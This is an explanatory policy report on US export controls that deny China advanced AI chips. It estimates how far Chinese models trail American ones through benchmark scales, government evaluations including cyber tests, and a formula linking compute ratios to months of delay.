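# How large and durable an AI lead must be to justify denying rivals computing power

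## What is compute denial, and what is it meant to achieve?

Compute denial is government policy that keeps a rival from buying, making or renting advanced AI chips, which supply the computing power ("compute") that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States has pursued such a policy against China since October 2022. The policy is meant to keep the United States ahead at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Supporters usually state the benefit as a lead of some number of months or years, but that figure doesn't show how much of the lead is due to the chip restrictions, or what a country can do with it before its rival catches up.

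### What the chips do

An AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Running one consists almost entirely of multiplication and addition. An AI chip can do many thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary processor, and developers link these chips into clusters that act as a single machine. The largest training clusters grew from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025, according to *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from RAND, an American policy research institute.

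Training sets the model's parameters. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. The software then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. Repeating this over trillions of words occupies a large cluster for weeks or months, but the developer does it once per model. In a later stage, the model attempts math or programming problems, and the software reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

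Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses its parameters to produce an answer without changing them. Each answer takes little computing power, but the total grows with every answer, and running twice as many copies of a model takes about twice as many chips. Training can now include having a model attempt millions of practice problems, which requires running it, so chips suited to inference help with training too.

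### Why chips and not ideas or people

A developer also needs ideas and skilled people, but a government can do much less to keep those from a rival. Chinese developers can read published research as soon as anyone else, and any number of developers can use the same idea at once. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers or countries, and China trains many of its own. Chips are easier to withhold because they are physical objects, which can be in only one data centre at a time and can't be copied like a file. Better chips also overtake them within a few years, so a buyer who loses access to new ones falls behind even while keeping the old ones.

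*How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a supply chain for advanced chips that depends on very few firms. The Dutch company ASML is the only producer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and cost more than $100 million each. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads the world in manufacturing advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those that AI developers want. The US government therefore needed cooperation from only a handful of governments and firms to restrict supply. Some computing power still gets past the export controls through smuggling, shell companies and machines rented abroad, but ideas are harder to restrict because they have no comparable chokepoint.

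### The controls from 2018 to 2026

The current campaign began with chipmaking tools in 2018, when the United States started pressing the Netherlands to block the sale of an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC would otherwise have acquired its first such machine in 2019. In October 2022 the United States extended the campaign to AI, restricting sales to China of both advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* notes that the rules also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants. AI Frontiers traces the rules to evidence officials had been following for scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more compute. Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar controls on tools.

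The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, left the computing power largely unchanged, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. RAND calls this a specification error and says these chips enabled the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and based its limits on computing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less computing power but plenty of fast memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them.

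China legally imported around a million of these downgraded Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market in 2024, according to AI Frontiers. By comparison, the US commerce secretary told Congress that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce only 200,000 in 2025.

Policy then changed direction several times within a year. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The government required a licence for the H20 in April, which stopped sales, but relented in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. After a summit with Xi Jinping that autumn, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful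 chip. The Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case in January 2026, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

By then the obstacle was partly on the Chinese side. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Deliveries began only in August 2026, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and most of each company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters' reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter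 that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

A Chinese company that could no longer import a chip could still pay to use the same chip abroad, for example in a data centre in Malaysia. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict this by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the bill would extend existing export controls to the remote use of American technology where that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page lists no further action.

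The Commerce Department went ahead without it and, on 19 November 2026, put into force *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation from its Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. To limit remote access, the rule requires a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

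Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

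The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Its terms may change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Congress may also go further. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers had moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill. The Senate's version includes Senator Jim Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Many Republicans have since joined Democrats in calling for tighter chip controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

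### Delaying the best model, limiting the copies

Compute denial is meant to delay a rival's best model and to limit how many copies of any model the rival can run, whoever made it. People often conflate these two aims. The November rule covers both, since the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models.

Delay is the harder of these to achieve. RAND compares AI chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one flagship product, but cannot build it in volume or try many others. Even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their frontier models, so a country short of chips can concentrate what it has on a single project. In July 2025 AI Frontiers concluded from benchmark scores that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang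 Wenfeng, had said the year before that money had never been his problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". These claims are compatible, because benchmarks measure how close DeepSeek came to American models with the chips it had, not how close it would have come with more.

The delay from compute denial may also grow as training runs get larger. RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s, a leading American chip in 2025, might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, along with more energy and more difficult engineering.

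A shortage of chips more directly limits how many copies of a model can run. If each running copy does the work of an employee, a country's stock of compute determines how many such employees it can have. RAND put the American stock at roughly ten times the Chinese one in 2025, although a chart in the same commentary gives the United States 77% and China 12%, a ratio nearer to six. There were signs of scarcity in China. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it could not meet demand, and an executive at Tencent's cloud business warned that a lack of advanced chips could slow adoption. But AI Frontiers, which reports both, also cites press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused, many of them in badly run data centres, so poor management may have held back deployment as much as American policy did.

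Compute denial can aim to delay a rival's progress or to limit how many copies of a model the rival can run. The delay is measured in months, and the limit as the ratio of the rival's copies to the leader's. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the leader's chips is zero months behind, yet it can run only a tenth as many copies.

### The size, durability and added part of a lead

The size of a lead is the time between the leader reaching a given capability and the follower reaching it. Its durability is how long the lead lasts. A small lead can last longer than a large one. A follower who is six months behind stays six months behind indefinitely if both sides advance at the same speed, but catches up in two years if it gains three months on the leader every year.

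The added lead is the lead a country has with compute denial (L₁) minus the lead it would have had without it (L₀). Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and would have been five months ahead under free trade in chips. Compute denial has then added three months, and only those three can justify it. The other five come from factors such as larger investment or an earlier start, and the country would have them without the controls. Weighing all eight months against the costs of the controls therefore overstates the case for denial.

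Nobody can observe L₀, so every figure for the added lead depends on a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. Tarun Chhabra, head of national security policy at the American AI company Anthropic, has made a similar judgement about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports him as putting the American lead at six to nine months and saying that it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese firms had not practised distillation. By his figures, distillation cut the lead by about half. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in both figures, and neither shows how much of the lead is due to chips.

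Beijing's limits on the H200 chip also make the effect of American bans harder to calculate. An American ban on a chip that China would have rejected anyway adds nothing, unless Beijing rejected the chip out of fear of American bans.

The lead that compute denial adds can shrink over time and even become negative. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that export controls could give the United States a strategic advantage if transformative AI arrives within two or three years. If it takes a decade or more, China may build its own chip industry, and do so sooner because of the controls.

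People disagree about how large and lasting the added lead must be. Some argue that even a few months are valuable, because the leader can use them to find and repair weaknesses before a rival has the same tools. Others argue that only a year or more matters, because armies, industries and governments need at least that long to put a new capability to use. Still others argue that a lead matters only if it compounds, which might happen if AI sped up AI research and the leader advanced faster than the follower could catch up.

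## How far ahead is the United States, and how is the gap measured?

Analysts' estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese AI models anywhere from six weeks to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ mostly because analysts use different tests, convert scores into time in different ways, and define the gap differently. Some measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now, while others estimate how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level.

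### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that testers give to many models. No single benchmark is a good guide to a model's general ability, because models have different strengths and a test no longer distinguishes between them once they all get nearly everything right. Analysts therefore combine several benchmarks.

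The simplest measure is a weighted average of test scores. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) uses one for its Intelligence Index. The October 2026 version has nine tests and gives a quarter of the weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The company chooses the weights, and a point gained on an easy test counts as much as a point gained on a hard test with the same weight.

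Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, takes difficulty into account. It uses one table of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. (CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls.) In its version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

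p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the task succeeds half the time. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts the abilities into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

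The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rests on the same idea. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains that Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how steeply its scores rise with ability. Models don't all have to take every test, and the index relies less on hand-picked weights, although people still have to choose the tests. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158.

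### Turning points into months

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the capability the follower has now. Analysts can look it up in past scores. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the capability the leader has now, so analysts have to forecast it.

Suppose the follower is D points behind, the leader has been gaining a points a month, and the follower gains b points a month. Then

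backward-looking gap = D / a

forward-looking gap = D / b

A lead can be measured as the time since the leader had the follower's current score, or as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trends to scores on Epoch's scale. Anthropic had been gaining about 18 points a year, even without counting Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model it launched in April for selected organisations. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI had been gaining about 14. At those speeds, a six-point lead would mean that Anthropic had Moonshot's current score four months ago and that Moonshot will need a little over five months to reach Anthropic's.

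Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier rises in steps, and a follower's model usually scores between two American ones. Counting from the release of the American model just above the follower understates the gap, and counting from the one just below overstates it. Analysts can instead draw a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, but this can hide a sudden change of pace.

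Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (2026) measures the gap daily and averages the results. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The average gap was four months, or eight points.

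Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The rule about significance probably explains part of the discrepancy, because each score has a margin of error of several points and a model can therefore trail for some time before Epoch counts it as behind.

### Estimates up to mid-2026

On Epoch AI's scale, every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

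Many of the 2026 estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States, since Chinese laboratories made the strongest open-weight models of the period. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's open-weight comparison put the gap at three months and seven points, so on this measure open-weight models had not narrowed the gap by May 2026.

CAISI's best-known estimate is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields, was about eight months behind and performed much like GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had made the model look level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The results differed because CAISI and DeepSeek chose different tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. They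 scored 44% and 60% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46% and 63% on a non-public set of abstract puzzles. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those that made DeepSeek look bad.

Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model six months behind overall, level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025, and four months behind in hacking, level with Opus 4.6 of February 2026. CAISI also compared it with Mythos Preview, and the gap depended heavily on the test. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Mythos Preview 95%, a difference within the margin of error. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. The contest was too easy to separate them. In *Are Open Models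 Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue for a similar reason that it is a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, since every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures hacking skills alone. It estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

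The institute also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model must carry out a long chain of steps without help. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new. The institute treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

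### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, the building of web pages and other things users see. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". scaling01 calculated the gap in several ways within days of the release:

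| Scale | Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Backward, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 (central estimate 1.5) |
| Artificial Analysis index | Backward, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Epoch's scale | Backward, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch's scale | Backward, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch's scale | Forward to Mythos Preview, trend of Moonshot alone | 8.6 |
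| Epoch's scale | Forward to Mythos Preview, trend of all Chinese laboratories | 11 |

The largest disagreement among the backward-looking figures comes from the choice of tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Fable 5, then 37 days old. scaling01's preliminary calculation on Epoch's scale placed it between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is good at both. Epoch's scale also includes FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test on which K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

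The gap calculated on Epoch's scale is also imprecise. K3 scored 155.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch's table, the low end of that interval is close to the score of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and the high end is close to that of GPT-5.5, released in late April 2026. The gap could therefore be anywhere from roughly three to seven months.

Trend lines give longer gaps, probably because K3 did better than scaling01 expected from earlier Chinese models. The lines are the better guide if K3 was an outlier, but they are out of date if Chinese progress has sped up. Extended into the future, the Chinese line crosses the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never does on Epoch's scale.

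For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 first estimated a score for Mythos Preview, because Epoch had none. Converting a figure from Anthropic's own version of the scale gave 161, which is 5.5 points above K3. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year, a rate that would close that gap in a little under five months. Moonshot's fitted line runs slightly below K3's actual score, so it reaches 161 a bit later, on 23 December 2026. The line for all Chinese laboratories reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, with a 90% interval from late December to mid-June.

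The 8.6- and 11-month gaps in the table start on 7 April, the day Anthropic launched Mythos Preview. The remaining wait from K3's release was 5.3 to 7.7 months. Writers who quote a forward-looking gap should state its starting date, which changes the answer here by more than three months.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. His estimate fits Epoch's scale much better than it fits the Artificial Analysis index.

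### The joint cyber test of Kimi K3

A week after the release, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave K3 two kinds of hacking task and compared its results with those of the most capable American models. They had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not lower the scores.

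ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model tries to turn each one into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 reached it on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, and the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

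The other task, "The Last Ones", is an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts.

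UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited the tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network also has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Even with these limitations, the comparison at the highest stage of ExploitBench is hard to dismiss, and a general index would not have revealed it. A model can be a few months behind on average and still lack an ability that matters a great deal to an attacker. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain such uneven results.

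### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the position in December 2026

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to customers on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53.

Four days later Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the new version and the leader scored 58, so the gap grew from three points to 12. On a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, K3.1 Pro got 37%, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5. On scientific research tasks it got 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. In coding, it came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with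 67%. But on FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private, no open-weight model got more than 28%, while Opus 5.5 got 46%.

A developer that tuned its model to familiar tests would probably see a drop like this. But Artificial Analysis removed three tests and added two, which changed what the questions covered as well as how private they were, so some of the drop may reflect what K3.1 Pro is bad at.

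*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures for the gap in time. It uses another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, and 52 days before customers could first use K3.1 Pro. By the same method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

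By 3 December K3.1 Pro's gap had grown to 93 days, although the model had not changed. A follower falls one more day behind every day until its next release, so an estimate made on launch day always gives the smallest gap. Claude Fable 5.2 was the leader by 3 December, with 368 points.

It is uncertain whether any Chinese model has matched Mythos Preview, because nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between it and K3.1 Pro. The two can be compared indirectly through Fable 5. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview at 161 on Epoch's scale, about level with Fable 5's score of 160, and K3.1 Pro is ahead of Fable 5 on the Progress Index. If both comparisons hold, a Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview in general ability by 23 October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview launched and two months earlier than Moonshot's trend had implied.

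There are good reasons to doubt this comparison. It joins two different scales, and K3 had done relatively better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on Epoch's. K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index but far behind it on the revised Humanity's Last Exam, where Fable 5.1 got 60%. In hacking, K3 was far behind the leading models in July, and its successor's higher general score doesn't show that it can now build full exploits. A Chinese model has plausibly caught up with Mythos Preview on general benchmarks, but there is no comparable evidence for hacking.

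### What the figures leave out

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and laboratories finish models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the launch. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and suggested that K3 looked so close partly because American laboratories were holding back their best models. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, so the measured gap is off only by the difference between the two countries' release delays. scaling01 thinks American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, which could make the true gap about a month longer than the measured one.

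Tuning models to public tests also makes the gap look smaller. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, which beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested hacking or handling long documents. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark found the scores exceptionally strong but saw a brittleness that suggested tuning. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but CAISI had found a similar pattern in DeepSeek's model, which was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's own.

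Tests can also be too easy for the leader, as the mathematics contest was for Mythos Preview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Estimates of the gap are therefore least reliable in the area where a lead might matter most.

The same gap in months also represents a bigger difference in ability when progress speeds up. thezvi made this point about K3, writing that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now". scaling01 reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader five months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower can, and a leader eight months ahead, four times as long.

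A benchmark score also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, or how much computing power it can give each copy. Developers can raise a model's score substantially by setting it to use more computing power on each task. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the new Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task. Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort for its benchmark scores. A country with few chips can do that for a benchmark, but may not be able to do it for millions of users.

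Chinese models can cost less to run than American ones. A long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, while the institute estimated that it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' list prices. A limited supply of chips can support more runs of a cheaper model, but the price per run doesn't measure how many runs China's chips could support at once.

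## How many months of lead does compute denial add?

On current estimates of how fast AI improves, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power should trail by about seven months. Export controls explain only part of China's chip shortage, so the lead they add is smaller, probably around three months. Both figures come from a formula that converts a ratio of computing power into months, and both depend heavily on uncertain inputs.

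### From a ratio of chips to a number of months

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer who learns to reach the same capability with half the computation has, in effect, twice as many chips. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, that the follower's grows at the same rate, and that the follower has 1/R of the leader's. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, once growth has multiplied its effective compute by R:

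G^T = R

T = ln(R) / ln(G)

If G and R are both 10, the delay is one year. Faster growth shortens the delay because the follower closes the same gap sooner.

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. With R = 10, that growth alone gives a delay of 1.6 years. But algorithms also improve. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Multiplying 4.2 by 3 gives G = 12.6 and cuts the delay to 11 months.

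Newer estimates of both inputs are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for software progress, which includes better training data as well as better algorithms, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the two rates gives G = 50.

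| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain from software | G | Delay when R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2× | none | 4.2 | 19 months |
| 4.2× | 3× | 12.6 | 11 months |
| 5× | 2× | 10 | 12 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50 | 7 months |
| 5× | 50× | 250 | 5 months |

The software figure is the weakest input because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks saturate too quickly to support long trends. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Its central estimate is outside Epoch AI's interval and would shorten the delay to just under five months.

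Growth in training compute may also slow. Training compute has grown faster than the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 2.5 times a year, and it can't do so forever. If training compute also grew 2.5 times a year, the delay would be eight and a half months.

The formula also assumes that a software improvement helps everyone equally, which may understate the follower's disadvantage. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. With improvements of this kind, a shortage of chips sets the follower back further than the raw ratio implies. But the experiment used far less compute than any commercial model, so nobody knows how strong the effect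 is at the frontier.

Because the formula uses logarithms, each additional month of delay requires the ratio to grow by the same factor, about 1.4 at G = 50. Halving the follower's chips adds about two months, whether it starts with a fifth or a fiftieth of the leader's compute. A one-year delay requires a ratio of 50 to 1, and a two-year delay 2,500 to 1.

### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. The ratio is about seven, which falls between the two figures in RAND's commentary. With G = 50, it implies a delay of six months.

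Current production is far more lopsided than the accumulated stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Adjusted for differences in chip performance, Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, and Nvidia's equals 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6% on the estimates most favorable to Huawei.

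McGuire reached similar figures a year earlier by combining Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans with deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. He estimated Huawei's output at 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

These percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia rather than China with the United States. Nvidia sells worldwide, and China has other chip designers, such as Cambricon. But the United States also has other suppliers, such as Google, whose shipments of its own chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

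Single sites show a similar gap. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate gives Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest known AI data centre. That figure seems to include a building that won't open until late December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation since August, about 5% of Colossus 2's 1.5 million. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 104,000 once the new building is running and 141,000 by early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million.

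Counting H100-equivalents probably overstates what Chinese chips can do, since the conversion uses theoretical speed and ignores software. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, McGuire reports. Running a finished model on Ascend chips has proved easier than training one. DeepSeek ran R1 on them but couldn't complete a training run for a successor, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

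This appears to be changing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim, among others. If the claim is true, training on domestic chips is possible, though not necessarily competitive in cost or speed.

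### Why Chinese models are closer than the chips suggest

Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, and the best open-weight models trailed by about four months in early 2026. The older inputs give delays of 11 and 19 months, which are far too long. The newer inputs give a delay that matches the earlier average but exceeds the 2026 figure by three months. This match supports the newer inputs less than it seems to, because researchers estimate software progress partly from models that reach an old score with less compute, as successful followers do.

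DeepSeek-R1 also arrived sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 used a tenth as much compute as OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. The formula gives a delay of seven months, but by Raschka's measure R1 was a little over four months behind.

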